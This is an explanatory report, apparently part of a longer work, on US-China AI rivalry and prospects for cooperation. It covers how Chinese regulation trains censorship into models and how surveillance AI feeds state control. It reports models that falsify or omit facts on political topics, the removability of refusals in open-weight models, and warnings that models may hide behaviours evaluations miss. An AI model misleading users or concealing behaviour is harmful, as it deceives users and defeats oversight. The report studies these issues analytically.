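# Can liberal and authoritarian states cooperate on AI? The US-China rivalry as a contest of values

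## The claim that US-China AI rivalry is a contest of values

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over it for wealth, military strength and influence. Many American officials, company leaders and scholars believe the rivalry is fundamentally about whether the political values of a liberal democracy or those of a one-party state will prevail. This view can be called the values contest. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, listed "the prestige and reach of liberal values" among the stakes, along with American prosperity and security.

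Companies in both countries build AI systems that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, and neither government controls what the other's companies release. If the rivalry is a contest of values between states that want incompatible kinds of society, agreements on these dangers look unlikely, and perhaps unwise. But governments that overestimate the role of values may pass up agreements that would have made both countries safer.

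### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 the most capable model has always been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Through about the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap was always between four and 14 months.

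Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) point to a similar lag in 2026. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June 2026 performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as well on cyber tasks as one from February 2026.

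The gap looks tiny when measured in percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had the top models 2.7 percent apart. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower. The result clearly depends a lot on the measure, perhaps because top models score near the maximum on some tests, which leaves little room for a gap. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 99.5 on one set of hard school mathematics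 problems. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1.

The American lead in AI models is probably between four and nine months, and observers disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as the upper end in late November and named a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as one of the causes. The Council on Foreign Relations piece suggested that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. China has the advantage of more strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens of them, compared with three American frontier champions.

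The American position is firmer in hardware. The American company Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, according to Emmie Hine of Yale's Digital Ethics Center in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The US government uses export controls to restrict foreign sales of the best chips and the machines that make them. In 2025 its page for the *AI Action Plan* described America as the world leader in data-center construction and in the performance of computing hardware. Chinese companies responded to the chip shortage with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, DW (2026) reported. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. The US also depends on China, which by Hine's figures mines about 70 percent of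 the world's rare earths and processes 90 percent.

### What "liberal AI" and "authoritarian AI" mean

Liberal AI is built and governed under a liberal state, and authoritarian AI under an authoritarian one. People use these terms for states, policies and the models themselves, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Calling a state "liberal" or "authoritarian" tells us only whose laws a developer lives under. Applied to policies, the label describes what a government does with AI and what it demands of the people who make it. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024), written for the think tank Third Way, compares the two countries in this sense. It associates the United States with privacy, free speech and the rule of law, and China with deference to authority, social harmony and "rule of state". It also cites the Chinese regulator's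 guideline that AI software should reflect "the core values of socialism". Applied to a model, the label describes behavior, such as how the model answers a question about Taiwan.

A country's political values don't always match what its companies do or how its AI models behave. American technology companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian surveillance and sometimes actively support it, according to *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CAISI downloaded the open-weight model GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and noted that whoever runs such a model can remove its refusals. The developer's nationality therefore does not determine how a given copy will behave.

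Liberal governments also care about the politics of models. The Trump administration's plan of July 2025 calls for federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". A purchasing rule is much weaker than a rule for every public service in the country, but in this respect the two policies differ in degree rather than in kind.

### Four levels of cooperation

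Whether the two states can cooperate depends heavily on what the word covers. Four levels, in growing order of difficulty, keep the question manageable:

1. **Talking and warning.** Officials explain what worries them and tell each other about accidents. An example is the regular high-level dialogue on emerging technology that NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* proposed to hold with China. NSCAI was the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021.
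2. **Exchanging safety practice.** Governments or laboratories share ways of testing models and making them safe. The American and British testing institutes did this as allies in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model. Rivals could in principle do the same.
3. **Accepting limits.** Each side gives up something it could otherwise do, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped their nuclear arsenals. Limits usually need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement.
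4. **Building or governing AI jointly.** The parties share a laboratory, or hand real authority to a common body such as an international AI agency.

### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates of the values contest seldom lay out their reasoning in full. Assembled from their writings, it runs like this:

1. AI carries values.
2. AI strengthens the form of government that uses it, and helps that form of government to spread.
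3. A lead in AI may decide whose values prevail.
4. Authoritarian states do not reliably keep agreements.
5. So relations between the United States and China over AI will be mainly competitive.

The 2021 commission gave the view its best-known wording. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that the "AI competition is also a values competition". They called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes individual liberty. Schmidt wrote in a Project Syndicate essay the same year that the AI revolution underlies a "contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism". The commission went further in its chapter on competition. It listed China's advances in research, business and telecommunications, and stated that they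 raise a national security concern only because "a single-party authoritarian regime" leads the country and threatens American interests.

The Trump administration's version puts more weight on winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards. It calls for open models "founded on American values" and for the government to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Its chapter on diplomacy (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) tells officials to promote rules abroad that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei have also argued that democracies should lead in AI.

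The premises differ in how much cooperation they would rule out. If the only true premise is that AI carries values, building a model jointly becomes very hard, because the model has to give some answer about Taiwan or about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The other levels of cooperation remain possible. For example, two governments can compare tests of whether a model helps people make a pathogen without agreeing about press freedom.

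If AI also strengthens a form of government and spreads it, a joint project would strengthen the other side's political system. Sharing some safety techniques becomes suspect too, because a technique that makes a model reliably refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse political ones. An agreement to limit surveillance would have almost no chance. The Center for a New American Security rated the potential for cooperation in four areas. It rated the use of AI for state power "negligible", norms of war and the ethics of genetic engineering "low", and catastrophic risks "medium-low". These are one think tank's judgments, but they fit the premise because the prospects are worst where the two systems of government differ most. The premise is not a reason to refuse limits on, for example, the use of AI to design pathogens.

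The claim that one side could gain a decisive lead does the most damage to cooperation. A decisive lead is one large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals for a long time. If such a lead is within reach, the side in front would give up its chance at it by accepting a limit on capability, and the side behind would be accepting defeat if the limit froze the current order. The Center for a New American Security expected even near-equal capabilities to set off a race to the bottom, and it urged "decisive technical superiority" over attempts at cooperation that it thought unlikely to succeed. But a government that fears its rival will get the decisive lead also has a strong reason to want limits on everyone, and with a gap of only some months, neither side can be sure whether it will be ahead or behind.

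Distrust of authoritarian states is a reason for caution about agreed limits and joint institutions when a state could gain by secretly breaking its commitments. Good verification would greatly weaken this objection. It has little force against sharing warnings, since the sender gives up almost nothing. Liberal governments can be unreliable too. President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long an American promise would last.

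Even if every premise holds, the two countries can still talk, warn each other, and cooperate on the safety practices that are of little use for censorship. The 2021 commission wanted the United States to win the competition, but it also wanted a standing dialogue with Beijing and targeted cooperation on problems such as climate change and disaster relief. The serious advocates mostly defend "mainly competitive", which is a much weaker conclusion than "no cooperation".

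### Drexel's three models

Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, thinks that American leaders rarely ask how exactly the rivalry would decide AI's values. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) distinguishes three answers that usually stay implicit.

*Breakaway dominance* is the idea that values follow power. Whoever masters AI first becomes so strong that its institutions and norms spread by themselves, as British law and language spread on the strength of the industrial revolution. On this model, only speed matters, and nobody needs a policy on values. Drexel doubts that the model fits AI, because it requires a breakthrough that its owner can defend, and Chinese laboratories trail by only months, at a fraction of the cost. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The best counterargument is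 that AI might begin to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Drexel thinks this is unlikely, but American companies may already be pulling ahead by using AI to build AI, which makes it harder to dismiss.

*Encoded values* is the idea that makers build their ethics into tools, which then carry those ethics to users. Drexel's modern example is the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and to resist central control. In Drexel's account, China encodes its values deliberately. Its regulations require models to uphold "core socialist values", and Beijing spends tens of billions of dollars a year on surveillance tools, platforms and standards that suit the party. Its low prices give it an advantage in poorer countries. Drexel argues that the United States lacks both a clear idea of what democratic AI should do for citizens and the will to spread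 it, and that American companies have helped to build China's system.

The internet example also counts against the model. China turned a technology with libertarian principles in its basic protocols into an instrument of censorship. Drexel concludes that values in technology need active defense. Another lesson is that the values of a technology's makers may matter less than the power of the government that rules its users, which would weaken the premise that AI carries values across borders.

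*Emergent control regimes* are the shared rules and institutions that powers develop over time to govern a dangerous technology. Drexel's example is nuclear weapons. In 1945 nobody could have predicted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the test bans or the verification that came with them, and the two superpowers reached these agreements during an arms race. This model allows for agreements between rivals, including limits, but Drexel does not soften his view of the Chinese government, which he accuses of treating individual autonomy as a problem.

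Drexel dismisses meetings of scientists and joint exercises in attacking AI models as idealistic, and he values controls partly as a way to gain an advantage over a rival. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency and also pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive contest to build reactors abroad. Later caps on the number of nuclear weapons let the United States seek an advantage in their quality at lower cost. For AI, Drexel sees openings for such controls in autonomous weapons, AI-assisted gene editing and high-risk industries. The Soviet precedent suggests that Beijing might sign rules that Washington had designed to gain an edge, if they also gave Beijing something it wanted.

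Drexel thinks the three models are compatible, with different parts of AI following different ones, and that American policy focuses far too much on breakaway dominance. He proposes a presidential or congressional commission on democratic AI to correct this. His position shows that a committed believer in the values contest can accept that AI carries values and serves different forms of government, and still expect limits between the two states.

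### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government rejects the claim that the rivalry is a contest of values. Its main text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit of China's development partners. China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

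The initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers American export controls. It also says that companies selling AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the buyer's country, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". It calls for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, so on paper Beijing is willing to talk about the hardest level of cooperation.

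In its strongest form, this is a rule for living with disagreement. Each state governs AI at home, neither uses it to change the other, and they deal jointly with dangers that cross borders. They can do this without settling which society is better or changing their own political systems.

The rule is not neutral, though, because it lets each state decide which values AI should serve within its borders. A liberal would object that this abandons the people whom the state silences. The initiative names democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and promises respect for privacy, while Chinese authorities use AI to monitor the Uyghurs of Xinjiang. The rule also suits China as a target of export controls. Hine suspects that China's support for it blends sincere belief and diplomatic strategy. She also criticizes the phrase "American values" in Trump's AI policy as ill-defined and used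 mostly to attack China.

Some Chinese scholars also doubt that ideology will organize the rivalry. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, expected the two powers to form shifting alliances issue by issue rather than the fixed ideological blocs of the Cold War.

### The realist objection

Realist scholars of international relations think both governments misunderstand their own motives. In a well-known version of this view, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that great powers have no authority above them, can hurt one another, and cannot be certain of one another's intentions, so each seeks as much power as it can get, whatever its form of government. On this account, a democratic China with the same laboratories would alarm the United States about as much. The 2021 commission denied this, writing that China's progress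 would be no security concern under a different kind of government.

Some evidence supports the realist side. Hine points out that the first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations had quite different values but all organized their AI policy around competition with China. Shortly before the July 2025 plan, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again, as part of a trade deal in which Beijing eased its restrictions on rare earths. Governments that saw the contest mainly as a moral one would have found that deal harder to make. Under the plan, allies that undercut American export controls could also face tariffs, even if they share American values.

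But states do not fear all power equally. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Values, or at least a history of friendship, affect which capabilities states see as threats. The most plausible view seems to be that the size of China's AI effort would worry any American government, and that the nature of the Chinese state adds to the worry.

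Cooperation is still difficult on the realist view. Realists extend distrust to every government, including liberal ones, and expect each side to ask who gains more from any deal. But if the two states are competing for power, neither has to change its values before they can reach an agreement. The agreement depends instead on whether it roughly preserves the balance of power between them and whether each can see that the other is complying.

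## How political values get into AI models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers, and usually add filters that block certain questions and replies. Political values can enter at each step, whether or not anyone intends it.

Alibaba's Qwen models are a useful case for tracing how Chinese law affects a model's answers, because so many people outside China build on them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and that developers had derived more than 300,000 other models from it. On the American side, Anthropic publishes the document it uses to shape its Claude models, so its choices are unusually easy to see.

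### What the two governments require

China's basic rules for generative AI are the interim measures of 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, according to the law firm Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use a service that might sway opinion. Companies completed this filing for 238 services in 2024. The regulator also audits how models handle politically sensitive questions.

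The measures exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, so Alibaba could train a separate model for foreigners. But training two models costs much more than training one, which is probably one reason official views also appear in the versions that foreigners download.

"Core socialist values" is too vague a phrase to test, but the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, gives the details. It lists 31 types of risk and sets minimum sizes for banks of test questions and minimum scores for models. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials use it in the filing process, so ignoring it is risky for a company. The American editors of the English translation think it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the stricter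 parts in such a competitive industry. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek all helped draft the standard, including the tests that they have to pass.

The United States has no comparable rule for models offered to the public. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and be charged for shutting the system down. The order contains no question bank or pass rate, and a supplier can largely comply by disclosing its model's instructions and specifications.

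The order is not itself neutral, since its main example of a dogma to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion. It may also affect more people than its text suggests, because a company that sells one model to everyone might adjust it to please the government. Still, an American company can refuse the terms, give up federal sales and keep serving the public, while a Chinese company that refuses to file cannot legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

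### Choosing the training text

Under the Chinese standard, a developer must sample each source, such as a website or a dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must exclude the source. A newspaper that regularly criticizes the Communist Party would presumably fail. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and then filter everything that remains. Within these limits, developers choose their own sources, and they may use foreign text if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. Some companies have changed their data under pressure. The regulator says that after its 2025 campaign, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and wrote stricter rules for collecting web pages.

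American developers decide how much political text to include and where to get it. But much of their training text comes from the open internet, where the Chinese state has had a large influence on what is written in Chinese. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long overlaps with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents. These made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, but outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

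Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers, using Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained copies of it on different Chinese texts and asked each, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it is, as did a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. A copy trained on 64,000 news articles that the state controlled but had not scripted answered that it is not, and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". In this test, the change came from the state's text rather than from the Chinese language alone. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government than the original's almost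 80 percent of the time.

Llama 2 is small and old, and nobody outside the big AI companies knows how closely this experiment resembles their training. But the experiment shows that a government can influence a foreign model without any power over its developer. Waight and colleagues think this influence has been mostly unintentional so far, but their paper may prompt states to seek it deliberately.

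### Training on preferred answers

After the first stage, a model will continue almost any text in almost any direction. Developers then train it on answers that people or other models have written or graded. The Chinese standard requires developers to treat the safety of the model's output as one of their main measures of quality. It suggests "safety fine-tuning", further training on examples chosen to prevent risky answers, and at least one reviewer must approve each example. The state supplies the list of risks, but the company writes the instructions for its annotators and decides what a good answer to a delicate question looks like.

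A company can't have its model refuse every political question, because the standard also calls for a bank of questions that the model should answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Developers need answers on these topics that officials will accept, which probably pushes them toward endorsing the official line rather than staying silent.

The China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) looked for traces of this training in Qwen. The project asked about China's international reputation and made the model's reasoning begin with a line about remembering what its fine-tuning had taught it to say about China. Each time, the model wrote out the same list of instructions and then gave an answer that included nothing negative. The list is some evidence of such training, but the opening line presupposed that the instructions existed, and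 a model may invent a plausible list when asked for one. The one-sided answer is stronger evidence, although the opening line may have encouraged that too.

In the United States, the company that develops a model makes nearly all of these choices. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it to produce and rank example answers for training. By default, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, give balanced information on contested questions and keep its own views on the most divisive questions to itself. It should also state well-established facts even when some people dislike them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

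No American law required any of this. The document doesn't favor a party, but its emphasis on checks on power is plainly liberal, and a Chinese official could fairly describe the document as a political program. But Anthropic's competitors can write a different one, while the Chinese measures require every company that serves the domestic public to meet the same political demands.

### Filters and tests before release

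Filters work outside the model, screening what users type and what the model sends back. The Chinese standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which each company compiles itself and updates weekly. Providers must also suspend service to users who repeatedly enter illegal content, though each company sets its own threshold.

The standard's main pass rate applies to what the model produces before any other processing, so the developer has to train the censorship into the model itself. The censorship therefore remains when someone abroad downloads and runs an open-weight model such as Qwen, even though the download does not include the company's filters.

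The method that the standard gives for checking a service includes these tests:

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each kind of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
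| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

The company writes the questions and must update them every month. This gives it some room to choose easy questions, but the regulator's auditors may ask different ones. American companies don't have to pass a political test before they release a model to the public. They do test themselves, and Anthropic has reported a score of 94 percent on its own measure of even-handedness.

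### How the answers differ

Pan and Xu asked nine AI models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question to each model 100 times. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison after calling for an end to one-party rule, one of the Chinese models replied that he "is a Japanese scientist" known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The American models almost never declined to answer. Across all the questions, they missed the key facts in 6 to 10 percent of their answers, compared with about 22 percent for DeepSeek's model.

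Refusal rates differed even more. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Other Chinese answers left out relevant facts. One described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

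Training data can't fully explain the differences between the Chinese and American models. If it did, the Chinese models should behave much more like the American ones when asked in English, but Pan and Xu found that switching languages mattered less than where the model came from. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. One early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the gap, but regulation is the most plausible main cause.

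Their models date from 2023 and early 2025, and the US government's tests are somewhat later. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported only on capability and cost.

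The best evidence on current models comes from Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), published by the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in five languages, and scored the answers from least to most favorable to Beijing. Most of the Chinese models were more favorable to Beijing than most of the American ones, and Qwen3.8 Max was among the most favorable. But the two groups overlapped, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranking as slightly less favorable to Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation.

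The recent Chinese models in this test, except DeepSeek's latest, rarely refuse to answer. They more often endorse the official position, as one would expect under a standard that penalizes refusals. This may be worse for users, who can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing.

Results depend heavily on the questions. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and got a balanced answer in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The measures also reflect a political point of view. CAISI counts Communist Party talking points but has no matching count for American ones, and Ozerov judges praise of the Chinese government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This matters little for factual questions, such as who Liu Xiaobo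 was, but more for questions about which political system works best.

### How far the difference extends

On paper, the distinctly Chinese part of the rules is small. Only eight of the standard's 31 types of risk come under socialist values, and those eight include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which American companies also restrict. The other 23 include discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical information. The main rules an American developer would find foreign are the bans on subversion, separatism and harm to the national image.

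The tests broadly fit this. Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive topics, such as basic information about top leaders, and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models there. *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026), from the Swiss group EuroSafeAI, gave the Chinese model GLM-5 a score of 96 out of 100 for resisting uses such as propaganda and surveillance, and 82 for "anti-authoritarian alignment". The same model scored zero for sticking to the facts about contested historical events. The scoring rule was probably harsh, but the contrast is still striking, because it shows that a model can recognize authoritarian abuses in general and still repeat its own government's version of history.

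The line between political and nonpolitical tasks is blurry, though. Ozerov found that even in routine work, where a user may not notice, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, use official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China.

American models share some of the slant. When Waight and colleagues asked models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, the Chinese answer was more favorable to Beijing 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o. They found a similar pattern across 37 countries, with models describing a government more favorably in the local language if it controls the press. Those models are old, but Ozerov confirmed the effect of language in American models from 2026. The effect is much larger in Chinese models.

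Some American models even apply foreign censorship to people who live elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up, ran tests from Australia on ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism of five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so American companies do not have to accept this behavior.

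Researchers can also look for political differences inside models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared the internal patterns of activity, called features, in small Chinese and American models. Qwen3-8B had a feature for agreement with the Communist Party that Meta's Llama lacked, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism that Qwen lacked. Amplifying either feature made the model produce nationalist statements. Suppressing the Chinese feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Suppressing the American one had no notable effect, which suggests that Llama's normal answers didn't rely on it.

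### Whether retraining removes the difference

Qwen's training evidently did not erase all knowledge of Tiananmen, since the model could discuss it once Anthropic's researchers suppressed the party feature. Suppression is a laboratory method that someone has to apply each time the model runs, but ordinary retraining can also help. Ozerov found that some versions of Qwen fine-tuned by other developers endorsed official positions less often, although the original slant could still "creep out".

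The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It tested models from ten companies in several languages and found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives. The findings are compatible, because a developer can retrain a model on the topics it knows are censored but may miss a flattering account of a topic it didn't think to check. Most of the 300,000 models built on Qwen are probably for uses such as customer service or coding, so developers have little reason to check the models' answers about Hong Kong.

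So retraining reduces the difference but doesn't reliably remove it. It can also work in the other direction, as in the Llama 2 experiment, where training on a few thousand articles moved an American model toward Beijing's views. Even without retraining, Chinese models generally gave less favorable answers about China when Ozerov told them they were working in the United States. Values that people can shift this easily are a poor basis for sorting models into two permanent camps.

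### From different models to cooperation between states

AI models carry values, and the Chinese state puts some of them there on purpose. But this is mostly evidence that the two governments want their citizens to hear different things, which both governments already knew before they had chatbots. This difference only blocks agreements whose terms depend on the political content of models' output, such as a plan to build a chatbot jointly.

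Exchanging safety practices is harder, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The standard uses it for risks ranging from terrorism to subversion. American officials who agreed to share "AI safety" tests without checking which risks it covers could end up helping to test for loyalty to the party. They could avoid this by naming the risks they want to work on, such as help for terrorists, which both countries already want models to refuse.

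Sharing techniques that make models refuse more reliably could aid censorship, but Chinese developers already aim for their models to refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions. American help would probably add little to a censorship system that works this well without it.

A more serious worry is that a company that follows state orders to train its model to deny well-documented events might also follow orders to hide other things. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, Washington shouldn't rely on a Chinese developer's word about what a model will do, and any agreement about models would need independent tests.

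Such tests are easier for the US than for China. American researchers can download Qwen and search it for hidden behavior. Chinese researchers can't do this with Claude or with OpenAI's best models, because the companies keep the parameters secret. An agreement that relied on inspecting models would therefore require more from American companies than from Chinese ones, at least while the leading Chinese companies continue to publish their parameters.

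## How AI can strengthen a government and spread its methods abroad

A government can use AI to hold on to power even if the software has no political slant. Facial recognition identifies a protester in the same way whatever its makers think of Beijing. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI changes the scale, precision and cost of surveillance. Software can identify faces in a crowd in real time and scan millions of messages for keywords or sentiment, so a government can afford to watch many people constantly instead of a few people temporarily.

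The premise that AI strengthens authoritarian government and helps it spread rests on a loop with four steps, and each step needs its own kind of evidence:

1. **Unrest leads the police to buy surveillance AI.** Researchers have to show that the unrest caused the purchases, and not, for example, that fast-growing cities have more of both.
2. **The AI makes later unrest easier to contain.** This takes a comparison between places that differ in how much AI their police have but are otherwise alike.
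3. **The contracts give suppliers money and data, and their products improve.** The suppliers have to improve by more than they would have done without the police as a customer.
4. **The suppliers sell abroad, and foreign governments use the products to control their own people.** Sales records can establish the first half of this, but the second half requires evidence of what changed in the buying countries.

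### The loop inside China

Four economists have produced the main evidence on the first three steps. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, and 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies gave them. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

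Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a county and a province in size) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, AI purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether people protest there too, but it should have little to do with police budgets. Counting only the unrest that these conditions predicted, they found a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38. The method would fail if the weather affected purchases in another way, such as by damaging equipment, but weather alone did not predict purchases, so the method looks sound.

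The evidence that police AI reduces unrest is good but not conclusive. Weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. However, police forces choose how much AI to buy, and those that buy a lot may also have more informants or more capable officers. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Adjusting for police hiring also changed little. Other differences between police forces could still matter, and a drop in reported protests doesn't necessarily mean that the regime is more secure.

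The suppliers benefited too. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers. Before they won the contracts, these companies had not been increasing their software output faster than others.

It is less clear how much of this benefit was specific to police work. When Beraja and colleagues compared the security contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest, the security contracts again led to about ten more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value cut the difference to four, with a wide margin of error. The economists think this adjustment goes too far, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. But unlike money, footage of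 millions of people can come from few customers other than a state with many cameras and weak privacy law. The winners of security contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that the footage helped.

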